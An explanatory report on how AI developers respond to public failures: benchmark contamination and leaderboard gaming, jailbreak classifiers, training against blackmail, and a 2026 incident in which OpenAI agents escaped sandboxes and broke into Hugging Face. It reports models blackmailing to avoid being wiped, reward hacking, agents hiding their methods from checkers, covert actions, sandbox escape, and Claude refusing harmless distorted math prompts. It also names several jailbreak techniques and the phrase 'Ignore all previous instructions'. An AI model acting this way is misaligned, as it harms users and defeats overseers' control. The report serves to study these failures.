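Suppose a well-known problem is to work out how many rolls a baker has left after filling 12 trays with 8 rolls each and selling 30. The answer is 66. The table gives the answers of a model that has memorized "66", one that has memorized the steps (multiply the first two numbers and subtract the third), and one that understands the question.

| Version of the problem | Memorized the answer | Memorized the steps | Understands |
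|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 66 | 66 | 66 |
| A florist with buckets of tulips, same numbers | 66 | 66 | 66 |
| 15 trays instead of 12 | 66 (wrong) | 90 | 90 |
| 15 trays, and 30 rolls are slightly small but none are sold | 66 (wrong) | 90 (wrong) | 120 |

Changing the numbers in a question exposes only memorized answers. To expose memorized steps, a test must change the question's structure. The altered question must also be about as hard as the original, because a model that understood the question might still get the multiplication wrong if the baker had 1,573 trays of 847 rolls.

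### School arithmetic, 2024

In 2021 OpenAI published GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 school arithmetic problems, and by mid-2024 the best models were solving more than 95% of its test questions. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) had people write 1,205 new problems of the same kind, called GSM1k, without help from any language model. The new problems were matched to the old ones by number of steps and size of answer. People asked to pick the one new problem out of five were right 21.8% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. People also solved slightly more new problems than old ones in 15 minutes.

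Some models, including most of those from Mistral and Microsoft's Phi series, did up to 8% worse on the new problems. The leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did about equally well on both sets. Their developers may have kept the test questions out of the training data more carefully, or the models may have been good enough to generalize even if they had seen the questions. Zhang and colleagues favour the second explanation because Mistral's largest model was its only one with no sign of overfitting, and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone.

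The evidence of gaming was stronger among lesser-known open models near the top of a public leaderboard, many of which did much worse on GSM1k. Their developers had little reputation to lose and a lot to gain from a high rank. But leaked questions were probably only part of the cause. A developer can also fit a benchmark by collecting training data that resembles it, or by releasing whichever saved version of a model scores best on it.

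GSM1k works as a held-out test only for models trained before its problems are published. Its creators kept the problems private but promised to release them no later than June 2025.

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. Of the 25 models tested, 21 did better on the original questions than on a typical altered set. The drop was negligible for GPT-4o and larger for several small models. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names.

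The team, most of whom worked at Apple, also added irrelevant remarks to the problems. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of them are smaller than average. He has 190 kiwis, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. One small model's accuracy fell by more than 65% on such questions, and even o1-preview did markedly worse. Showing most models eight worked examples of the same problem without the remark hardly helped. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models were imitating steps from their training data and could not genuinely reason.

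That conclusion was too strong for the smaller drops. On 100 questions, a model whose true accuracy is 90% can easily score 87% or 93% by luck, though luck doesn't plausibly explain a 65% drop. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) re-analysed the benchmark and found that the effect of new names and numbers was not statistically significant. It also identified larger numbers in the altered questions as a possible cause of the drops. Mirzadeh and colleagues had tried to rule this out by keeping the numbers in a similar range and checking the models' arithmetic. The re-analysis left out the leading proprietary models and all recent models, so it doesn't settle how current models behave.

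Changing the numbers in a question doesn't guarantee that the question is new to a model either. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) points out that the templates come from GSM8K, so nobody can establish that their contents were absent from a model's training data.

### Newer models

The strongest recent models cope well with superficial changes. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) altered the same 100 problems in seven ways, with increasing severity. Stronger models mostly coped with changes of format and wording, but performance collapsed on questions with impossible premises, where a model should say that there is no answer. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) distorted the text of problems from the AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition, in 13 ways. Most leading models were hardly affected, while open-weight models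 (those anyone can download) lost up to 54% of their accuracy on average. Claude was an exception among the leading models because it refused many of the distorted prompts, perhaps because they resembled disguised jailbreaks. If so, a safeguard against one kind of failure lowered its mathematics score.

Deeper changes to the questions still lower models' scores. *GSM-SEM* (2026) changed the meaning of arithmetic questions, and all 14 model settings it tested, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 models, did significantly worse. Some of that drop may have occurred because the changes made some questions harder or less clear.

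*The Riddle Riddle* (2026) is more informative because it links the drop to memorization. It gave nine models real riddles and altered versions that look like riddles but have literal answers. One such question would be "What has hands and can clap?" The models solved 84.9% of the real riddles and 50.7% of the altered ones. The better a model had memorized a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely to solve the altered version. Training a model on a famous question can therefore make it worse at similar ones.

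### Trick questions that went viral

Letter counting was notorious enough for Anthropic to put an instruction about it in Claude's prompt. In a systematic test, *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) found that small open models scored about 33%, the rate expected from random guessing, and several nearly always answered "1". For the leading models, there are only scattered examples. Screenshots in *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026), for instance, show models that answer the "strawberry" question correctly but make mistakes on misspelled or invented words. These screenshots were chosen to show mistakes, so they can't be used to estimate how common the mistakes are.

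Researchers studied a newer trick question more thoroughly. In early 2026 people were asking chatbots whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away, and the models recommended walking, although the car has to be there to be washed. *The Model Says Walk* (2026) tested seven models on six phrasings of each of three scenarios. Six of the models together answered only 9 of 108 prompts correctly. As the distance grew, they switched from recommending walking to recommending driving much as they did when the destination was a coffee shop, so they were relying mainly on distance. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) treats this as one case of a wider bias toward the most prominent detail.

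The seventh model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, got 16 of 18 right. OpenAI released it in August 2025, months before the question became famous, so a targeted patch is unlikely to explain its score.

Prompt fixes for the question were fragile. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 the question 20 times without instructions, and it answered wrong every time. When a prompt told it to set out the situation and the task before answering, it was right 85% of the time. In a follow-up on Sonnet 4.6, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), the same method worked 100 times out of 100 on its own. It worked only 0% to 30% of the time inside the kind of long prompt that a real product uses, so a developer that tested only the short prompt would have thought the problem was solved.

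### Competing for a leaderboard score

Companies feel most pressure to raise a score when customers and journalists follow it. From 2023 the website Chatbot Arena let people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one, then turned the votes into ratings similar to those in chess. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta had tested 27 private versions of its models there before releasing Llama 4. The site published scores only for released models, so a company could test many versions and publish only the best result.

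Reporting only the highest score among several versions of a model raises the score even when no version is truly better, because the highest of several noisy measurements tends to be high partly by chance. Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice under different names and got scores of 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. Two slightly different versions of another model scored 1,059 and 1,097.

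In their most relevant experiment, they trained three copies of a small model that differed only in how much of their training data came from the Arena. On a separate set of Arena-style questions, the win rate against a rival model more than doubled, from 23.5% for the copy with no Arena data to 49.9% for the copy with 70%. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, did not improve, at 66.5% for the first copy and 65.9% for the second.

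The site's operators, who now call it Arena, disputed much of this. They pointed out that the uncertainty ranges of the two identical models overlapped, and that a language model, not human voters, had judged the training experiment. They estimated that testing 50 versions adds only about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that the advantage disappears as new votes come in. Singh and colleagues had argued from a simulation that the effect was much larger, but their figures are inconsistent (about 100 points from 10 versions in one place, about 50 from 20 in another). Arena also said that its rules had been public since March 2024 and allowed any company to test privately. It promised to mark scores as provisional when a company had tested more than ten versions at once.

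Most of the critics worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, but they disclosed this. Arena is probably right that they overstated the size of the effect. But as Willison objected, Arena's first reply did not address the incentive. A company that can submit dozens of models and hide all but the best has good reason to game the ranking. Meta had entered a version of Llama 4 that was tuned to please voters and differed from the one it released. When people noticed, the resulting criticism took away some of the prestige Meta had hoped to gain.

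### ARC-AGI-3, from 0.50% to 62.7%

The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit, designs tests that people find easy and AI systems find hard. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes plans for a third version of ARC-AGI, with hundreds of new interactive environments to make memorized answers useless. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that the score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people.

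When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, the highest score by a leading model was 0.50%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. This harness is simple software that is the same for every company's model and lets the model choose what notes to keep. Astra scored 99.9% with a second harness, which uses OpenAI's own methods for preserving the model's earlier reasoning.

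Many people compared the 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Sol's score came from the Standard harness, and admits that TNW had made the same comparison. On that same harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement.

It is harder to tell whether OpenAI improved Astra's general ability or trained it for this kind of game. ARC Prize scored Astra on unpublished games, so it can't simply have learned published solutions. But OpenAI could have built thousands of similar games and trained Astra on those. If it did, Astra should score high on new games of the same type but improve much less on other tasks that require exploration, such as working out how unfamiliar software behaves. If Astra's general ability improved, it should do better on both. OpenAI could help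 settle this by disclosing whether it trained Astra on imitations of the test, and ARC Prize could help by testing Astra on a format that no developer knew about in advance.

Astra's play offers some evidence of a broader skill. Astra invented a compact notation for the rules of each game and, with the second harness, needed fewer actions than the typical person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient. But a model without a broader skill might also play this way if it had trained on many similar games.

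ARC Prize calls the result "meaningful progress towards generalization" but does not claim that Astra is AGI, an AI that can learn any skill as efficiently as a person. It notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world.

### When the test is at fault

Sometimes an apparent gap comes from a flaw in the benchmark. One study reported that reasoning models fail at river-crossing puzzles with six or more pairs of people, but *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) pointed out that these puzzles can't be solved with the three-person boat the study used.

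A similar problem affected SWE-bench Verified, the most popular coding benchmark. It consists of 500 real software problems, and a model solves one if its code passes hidden tests. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model often failed. OpenAI found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In one, the tests required a function with a particular name that the problem never mentioned.

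About 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, were bad. A model that solved all the others and none of these would score about 84%. The best published score was 80.9%, so much of the gap between that score and 100% came from bad problems rather than weaknesses in the models.

Some of the gains were also suspect. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and its reasoning on one of them showed that it remembered the program's later release notes. OpenAI also found that its own model, one from Anthropic and one from Google could reproduce parts of problems or their official solutions.

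OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, where the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited that benchmark too. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and retracts the recommendation. Some tests rejected correct code, while others accepted incomplete fixes. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

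OpenAI had a motive to blame SWE-bench Verified because its progress on the benchmark had slowed, but outsiders can check the flaws it describes. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit on the forum LessWrong, found that 15 to 24% of the newer benchmark's cases were unsolvable.

### When a public gap leads to a general repair

A developer has most reason to make a narrow repair when it values the score more than the skill. A high Arena rank brings publicity, and training on Arena-style data is an easy way to get one. The car-wash question has even less commercial value because hardly anyone needs that advice, so a developer gains little from fixing more than the version people are sharing.

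Coding is different because customers use the skill every day. Programmers' own work is full of problems that no benchmark contains, so a model that has only memorized SWE-bench will soon disappoint paying customers. Hidden or newly written test questions also expose memorization, as long as developers can't easily imitate them.

But incentives alone don't determine how broadly a developer fixes a failure. Mistral's small models overfitted to school arithmetic while its largest one did not, even though the company presumably had similar motives for all of them. A strong model may learn a general skill from data that teaches a weaker one only the answers, so a developer can close a gap properly without trying especially hard.

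But even a strong model can't use general skill to pass a test that requires a function name the question never mentions. Once most of the unsolved questions on a benchmark are like that, a developer that keeps trying to raise its score is mainly rewarding memorization and lucky guesses.

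## Training experiments: whether fixing one failure fixes others like it

A strong model can sometimes learn a general skill from narrow training data. If fixes for harmful behaviour generalize in the same way, developers' incentives matter less, because a company that only wants to stop one embarrassing answer will also stop many similar ones.

Researchers who make a repair themselves can test whether it fixes similar failures better than outsiders who retest a finished product, because they know what went into the repair. They collect examples of a known failure, train a model or a classifier on some of them, and measure how it handles variants left out of the training. They also need to check that the model still answers harmless requests, since a model that refuses everything would pass any jailbreak test, and that it hasn't become worse at unrelated tasks such as mathematics.

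### Learning from a single jailbreak

In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested how much a developer can learn from one example of an attack. They prepared an unseen variant of each of six jailbreaking methods. One method hides a harmful request in a code. The defences learned from requests written in a Caesar cipher, which shifts every letter along the alphabet, or in ASCII, which turns letters into numbers. The unseen variant used Morse code.

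One example is very little to train on, so Peng and colleagues had a language model make 1,000 attempts to imitate each method's example, using different harmful requests. They then compared five defences on three language models. The best defence, a classifier that inspected incoming messages, needed only one example of each method to cut the success rate of new attacks of the same kind by 99.6% and of the unseen variants by 93.6%.

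Another defence, which searched messages for patterns of text, also cut the success of the kinds of attack used to develop it more than fifteenfold, but it lost much more of its effect on the variants. So a developer can get a narrow repair or a fairly broad one from the same published jailbreak, depending on the method. Without the imitations, 12% of all attacks still got past the best defence, compared with about 1.3% with the full set.

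This supports Barton-Cooper and Gleave's claim that defenders can block a class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. But each variant used a method that the defences already had examples of, so the experiment doesn't show how well they work against a new method. Refusals of harmless requests rose only slightly, but Peng and colleagues measured them on the same collection of ChatGPT conversations that had supplied the harmless training examples, so the effect on harmless requests is also uncertain.

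They also explain that a developer can't learn from a jailbreak until somebody notices it, and that even a fast fix comes too late if a single harmful answer can cause a disaster.

### Classifiers trained on written rules

Anthropic tried to defend against a class of jailbreaks by describing it in advance. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, wrote a "constitution", a set of rules about what a model may help with. The rules on chemical weapons allowed it to explain the properties of household chemicals but not how to purify restricted ones. A language model then generated examples of allowed and prohibited requests and answers, and the team added translations, paraphrases and known jailbreak techniques. They trained one classifier to inspect requests and another to inspect answers. The second could stop an answer partway through.

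With these classifiers, the system refused more than 95% of held-out jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the same model without them. To use them, Anthropic would have had to refuse an extra 0.38% of requests on its Claude website and spend 23.7% more on computing.

People had attacked an earlier prototype for more than 3,000 hours, for rewards of up to $15,000. Nobody got it to answer all ten forbidden questions in even half the detail of an unguarded model. But that prototype refused far more harmless requests than the later version, so its resistance is not a fair guide to how well a product a company could sell would resist attack. Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers* mentions a bounty programme in which someone found a universal jailbreak.

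Further testing revealed two general weaknesses. Attackers could scatter a harmful question through a piece of computer code and ask the model to reassemble it. They could also have the model refer to dangerous chemicals as "food flavorings", so that its answer looked innocent to a classifier that hadn't seen the request. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) responded with a classifier that reads the request and the answer together. Both attacks had relied on the old classifiers reading the two separately, so the change addressed their shared cause rather than just the two attacks.

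The new classifier cost 50% more to run, so the team looked for savings. The final version first checks every conversation with a linear probe, a simple formula applied to numbers the model already computes as it writes. The probe adds almost nothing to the running cost and passes about 5.5% of traffic to the new classifier. The table compares the versions. In it, a serious vulnerability is an attack that gets detailed answers to at least six of eight forbidden questions.

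| Version | Running cost, relative to the first generation | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Share of real requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| First generation, as rebuilt for the comparison | 100% | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| Request and answer read together | 150% | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier first, expensive one if needed | 28% | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, then probe and classifier combined | 3.5% | 0.005 | 0.050% |

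A safeguard that used to add almost a quarter to the cost of running a model now adds about 1%. This weakens one economic argument against classifiers, that their cost grows with every user.

The other improvements are less certain. Anthropic's advertised 87% fall in refusals comes from comparing 0.05% with the 0.38% in the 2025 paper. Compared with the rebuilt first-generation system, refusals fell by about a third. Testers found one serious vulnerability in the final version in 198,000 attempts. At the previous version's rate they would have found between one and two, so this is weak evidence that the final version is safer. Experts using automated tools had also found universal jailbreaks in the previous version outside the bounty programme.

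### What a classifier leaves in place

The classifiers don't change the model they guard, which would still refuse 14% of jailbreak attempts if Anthropic switched them off. A mistake in the 2025 prototype demonstrated this. One participant seemed to have found a universal jailbreak, but the model had been answering all along, and the system had sent out up to 128 more tokens, or fragments of words, after the classifier flagged an answer.

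A filter is a sensible way to deal with dangerous chemistry. The failure happens partly because the model knows chemistry, which students and chemists want it to know. A filter lets the developer keep that knowledge in the model and block some of its uses, although it can be hard to separate harmful uses from legitimate ones, as Anthropic found with Fable 5's first biology filter. The filter also covers only the subjects in its rules, so one trained on chemical weapons does nothing about fraud.

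A developer can reuse the written rules and most of the training examples for its next model, but it has to train a new probe because each model's internal numbers are different.

Filters are less suitable when the model causes harm without being asked to. Chemical instructions look much the same whoever asks for them, but a threat or an act of sabotage may consist of ordinary emails and commands that are wrong only in context. Developers therefore have more reason to change the model's behaviour in these cases.

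### Training a model not to blackmail

In 2025 Anthropic published tests in which models from several companies did harmful things in fictional dilemmas. In the best-known dilemma, a model that handles an organization's email learns that a man called Kyle is having an affair and is about to wipe the model. Some models threatened to expose the affair unless he called off the wipe.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, describe how Anthropic tried to fix this. They first considered whether some part of training had rewarded such behaviour, but concluded that the main cause was a gap in safety training. Almost all of the safety training for Claude 4 had consisted of chats without tools, and its lessons had not carried over when the model could send emails on its own. Anthropic's shorter account of the work, also titled *Teaching Claude Why*, reports that when Anthropic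 reran a smaller version of this training, harmful behaviour fell only slightly and then levelled off.

Claude had learned to refuse harmful requests in chats, yet it blackmailed people when acting as an agent. This is evidence against the idea that safety training carries over to new settings by itself.

The team then generated thousands of scenarios resembling the tests, each giving the model a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which it didn't take the unethical option, and measured how often it misbehaved across tests for blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. The results were disappointing until the team changed what the transcripts contained.

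| Training data | Amount, in tokens | Rate of harmful behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar scenarios, where the model behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, where it also reasons about its values | about 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas themselves | 3 million | about 1% |

The team got the better transcripts by telling the model to think carefully about ethics, then removing that instruction before training on its answers. The model's actions were much the same as before, but its explanations differed, and training on explanations worked far better.

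Training on the advice data did as well as training on the largest set of scenarios similar to the tests, with about a twenty-eighth of the data. This result was more surprising because the advice chats didn't resemble the tests. In these chats, a user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a rule or avoiding oversight, and Claude explained what it thought the user should do, without having to resist temptation itself.

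The result depended on the answers as well as the subject. Claude had revised every answer in the advice data to fit Anthropic's constitution, which describes the character and values the company wants Claude to have. When the team skipped that revision, the rate of harmful behaviour was 19%, hardly better than with no training. A company that copied the idea but used careless answers would probably have concluded that it didn't work.

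Anthropic also tested the models with a broader automated audit, which presents many situations unlike the blackmail test. Training on scenarios similar to the blackmail test didn't improve the audit results, while the advice data produced the best overall score. Kutasov and colleagues therefore warn that training on scenarios close to a test makes the test less useful, because the model stops failing it but still misbehaves elsewhere.

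Anthropic had used the narrower method on two of its products, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, training them on scenarios like the tests. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had trained with the broader methods. The models differ in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training. Still, a customer who had read about the blackmail and tested Sonnet 4.5 for it would have thought the problem was solved.

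Anthropic continued working on the problem after its results on the well-known test were no longer embarrassing. This fits the more favourable view of developers' incentives. But Anthropic had discovered the failure itself, and studying such failures is part of its public identity, so other companies may have less reason to persist.

Some later methods were even broader, training models on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about AI systems that behave well. Together, these documents and stories cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% in one experiment, even though the stories were not about blackmail. In smaller models, the benefit persisted through later reinforcement learning.

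Kutasov and colleagues don't recommend broad methods for every failure. They think it makes sense to train directly against a specific jailbreak, for example. They objected to doing so for blackmail because they saw blackmail as one symptom of a wider fault. They also don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to exploit badly designed rewards.

### Good behaviour under observation

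A model may also pass held-out tests because it recognizes that they are tests. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for deception, reported on an attempt to train models not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules or hiding relevant information. They taught OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to consult written principles before acting. Across a varied set of tests, o3's rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%.

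But the trained models also wrote more often in their reasoning that they were probably being tested, and further experiments showed that this awareness itself made covert actions rarer. The principles probably helped, but by less than the fall in covert actions suggests, and some of the improvement may disappear in ordinary use.

Any company that trains on staged dilemmas has this problem, since training on thousands of them could teach a model to recognize one. Anthropic used models whose initial training had ended before it published the blackmail scenario, so they can't have read about it. They might still have suspected that the scenario was staged, because it conveniently revealed that Kyle, the executive they could blackmail, was having an affair.

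### Automated repair of ten failures

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to fix ten failures, including sycophancy, jailbreaks, deception, hallucination and social bias. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read earlier research, proposed training methods and tried them on a small open model. Each attempt could use one graphics processor for about 30 minutes. The agents could see one another's results, and they worked until they stopped making progress or reached 48 hours.

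The scoring encouraged broad repairs. Each failure had three to five benchmarks from different sources, and each benchmark's score was the share of the gap between the original model and a perfect result that the new method closed. Chen and colleagues combined these scores with a geometric mean (the nth root of the product of n numbers), so an agent gained nothing from fixing two benchmarks if it made no progress on a third. A method that closes 60%, 60% and 0% of three gaps scores zero, although its ordinary average is 40%, while one that closes 30% of each gap scores 30%.

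For all ten failures, the highest-scoring method also improved the model's results on a benchmark that the agents had not been told about. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large, and to almost all tests with an automated auditor that questions a model over several turns. However, when the agents optimized a single benchmark, the results did not generalize, even though the agents, computing budget and model were capable of a broader repair.

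These gains amount to partial mitigation. In two of the sycophancy runs, for instance, the agents closed only 23% and 29% of the gap.

Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 researchers who had worked on AI safety for an average of two and a half years. Each could spend up to eight hours developing an idea, and their 30 ideas covered seven of the ten failures. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. An agent costs about $4 an hour in model fees, and the researchers earned $150.

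The contest was uneven, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The people submitted their ideas without seeing any results, while the agents could try about 150 methods and keep the best. With that many attempts, part of the winning score will be due to luck. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both improved the score and passed the check on the model's abilities. Researchers who could test and adjust their ideas might have avoided that. The comparison shows that automated search is cheap and productive, but not that the agents have better ideas.

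The checks for side effects also varied. In the main experiments, Chen and colleagues rejected any method that significantly lowered the model's scores in general knowledge, school mathematics or following instructions. In experiments with larger models, they also rejected methods that made the model refuse more harmless requests or notice more often that it was being tested. These are the two most likely ways a method could appear to fix a failure without fixing it, and a developer would need the extra checks to use such methods in a product.

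One experiment resembled real product development. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours choosing training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, working on all ten failures at once because fixing one can worsen another. Training on about 2,400 examples brought the model's score on an automated audit to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. But the early version had already received some safety training, and Sonnet 5 was optimizing for that audit, while the released model's training had to cover much more than ten failures.

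Chen and colleagues caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, usually by resubmitting the same method and hoping to score higher by chance. In ten cases, an agent built training data that imitated a benchmark's format and tried to hide this from the program that checked its code. A company that trains on imitations of a public test does much the same thing, usually without anyone checking.

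### Does cheap repair favour patches?

Automation could push developers toward either quick patches or thorough fixes, because it makes both easier. The earlier example, which uses invented numbers, helps separate the two effects. In it, the developer lost 5 units of reputation for each public failure and spent 1 unit on a patch, while fixing the whole class took 30.

| What automation changes | Patching one at a time for two quarters | Class-level fix | Class-level fix is cheaper after |
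|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 22.8 | 30 | 8 months |
| Single patches become free | 19.0 | 30 | 10 months |
| Both kinds of repair cost half as much | 20.9 | 15 | 4 months |

If automation makes patches cheaper but not class-level fixes, the developer has more reason to wait for failures and fix them individually. If it makes both cheaper by the same proportion, the class-level fix benefits far more, because most of the harm from public failures is lost reputation, which automation doesn't reduce.

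The experiments suggest that both kinds of training are becoming easier, but it is still hard to know what to train against. Chen and colleagues started with several validated benchmarks for each failure, and they note that new or rare failures have none. A publicized failure usually begins as one screenshot. If a developer gives the agents only that screenshot and a deadline, the repair is likely to be fitted to that one example.

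The choice between a patch and a class-level fix increasingly depends on how broad a test the developer builds, and building a broad one takes judgement as well as money. *Rapid Response* offers a cheap way to start for jailbreaks, using a language model to turn one example into a thousand. Chen and colleagues propose a similar tool for other failures, which would turn a few transcripts into a realistic evaluation, but they list it as future work.

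Easy repairs may also make developers too confident. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that automated safety research could look convincing while containing serious errors that neither people nor AI systems notice. A developer would then be confident in an unsafe model. This risk is smaller when developers can use a benchmark to determine whether a method worked, but it becomes serious if a company treats success on ten measurable failures as evidence about failures it can't measure.

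### The comparison with software security

In *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?*, Williams-King, Oberman and colleagues (2025) argue that AI safety training is repeating the software industry's cycle of attack and patch. Someone finds a jailbreak, the developer blocks it, and similar ones still work. They predict that attackers will keep winning until developers adopt a different kind of defence.

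Their argument has three main parts. First, a language model receives its instructions and the user's text as one stream of words, with no firm boundary to stop the text from acting as an instruction. Older programming languages such as C have a related weakness that lets attackers pass off data as program code. Second, new attacks are much easier to make than new defences. Third, developers add safety after a model has already learned from an enormous range of text, so training can't cover every form a harmful request might take. A version of GPT-4o refused to list tools for breaking into a car when the question and answer were in the same language, but Williams-King and colleagues got the list by asking in Japanese for an answer in English.

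The blackmail work supports the last point. Anthropic's safety training covered chats but not agentic tasks, and the model failed when acting as an agent. Training on scenarios similar to the blackmail one then fixed little beyond those scenarios.

The claim about cost holds up less well now. When Williams-King and colleagues wrote, some jailbreaks required only a sentence, and "Ignore all previous instructions" had worked on OpenAI's models for 22 months. The attackers who found universal jailbreaks in Anthropic's first-generation classifiers needed 27 hours on average, by their own estimates. The UK AI Security Institute's tests also found that attacks on the best-defended subjects now take hours. A defender can train against a whole family of attacks after seeing one example, and run the resulting classifier for about 1% of the cost of running the model. Attackers adapt to each new defence,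 and no known defence stops them all. But an attack that takes an expert several days is out of reach for most people who might misuse a model.

Adding safety late can still produce broad results. The advice data and the stories were both added late, and their effects spread well beyond their subjects. Anthropic calls this principled training because it teaches a model the reasons for good behaviour. Williams-King and colleagues use "principled" more strictly. They want systems with guarantees, such as a mathematical proof or at least a calculated limit on the probability of harm, and none of the training experiments provides such a guarantee.

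Software engineers found a way out of one such cycle. Memory errors account for about 70% of reported software vulnerabilities, and programmers can avoid nearly all of them by using a language such as Rust or Python instead of C. This works because a memory error has an exact definition, so the language can rule it out. Nobody has an equally exact definition of a harmful answer. Williams-King and colleagues accept that the guarantees people most want depend on human intentions, which are hard to formalize. AI developers therefore have no equivalent of a safer programming language to switch to.

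## Incident reports: what developers changed after AI agents entered outside systems in 2026

Most of the failures described so far embarrassed a developer or helped a user do something harmful. In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI (models that carry out long tasks by running programs and using tools) broke into another company's computers without being asked to. The incident drew intense attention from the press, legislators and rival developers. If such attention leads developers to repair causes as well as symptoms, the effect should be easy to see in what they changed afterward.

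### A repair that lasted three days

OpenAI was testing several models in sandboxes (isolated virtual computers) on a set of hacking exercises called ExploitGym. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents escaped through an internal service that supplied software packages. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, looking for solutions to the exercises.

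The trouble had started in training, when an agent left a note for other agents in the package service on 12 May. On 26 May an agent reached the internet. One team at OpenAI noticed such behaviour in late May. By 4 July the agents were so active that the service crashed. The security team blocked one known route to extra privileges, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service, and the tests resumed. By 8 July the agents were using other routes to exchange messages and reach the internet again.

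The July repair fixed only one failure, but publicity can't explain that, because the public didn't yet know about the failure. The people leading the response saw a broken service and didn't understand what the agents had been using it for, although another team had seen the agents' messages weeks earlier. The patch was narrow at least partly because this information hadn't reached the people making it.

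OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face break-in on 20 July. That same day, it shut down the service that ran its training sandboxes, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. OpenAI told the public the next day.

### What OpenAI blamed, and what it changed in August

OpenAI named several causes. One was reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task as intended. In a training run that contributed to the main model involved, attempts to find hidden files or probe the surrounding systems became more common, and training rewarded them. Another cause was the test, which had 898 exercises, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These made up 93% of the exercises that agents discussed with one another. The agents rarely gave up on a task that looked impossible.

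The third cause is that OpenAI ran this test without the safeguards it had for its customers. When it later ran the exercises with ChatGPT's usual system prompt and surrounding software, the tendency to attack infrastructure fell, in the best case by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI also had monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before acting, but did not run them on this test. It estimates that the current version of these monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. As with the uneven defences against jailbreaks, the developer had a better method but was not using it everywhere.

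On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. The company's largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*. The pauses gave engineers time to make the changes in the table.

| Change | Kind of repair | What it leaves in place |
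|---|---|---|
| Stronger isolation of sandboxes and networks | Class-level fix, in aim | The tendency to look for a way out |
| Monitoring of all training and tests with tools, for models as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol or more so | Class-level fix, in aim | The same tendency, and anything the monitors miss |
| Rewards for reporting a broken task or stopping safely | Root-cause fix, in aim | Tasks that still reward cheating |
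| Training to distrust instructions from unauthorized agents | Root-cause fix, in aim | Misbehaviour by a single agent |
| Rules on who must respond to an alert and who can stop a run | Root-cause fix to the response process | The faults that trigger the alerts |

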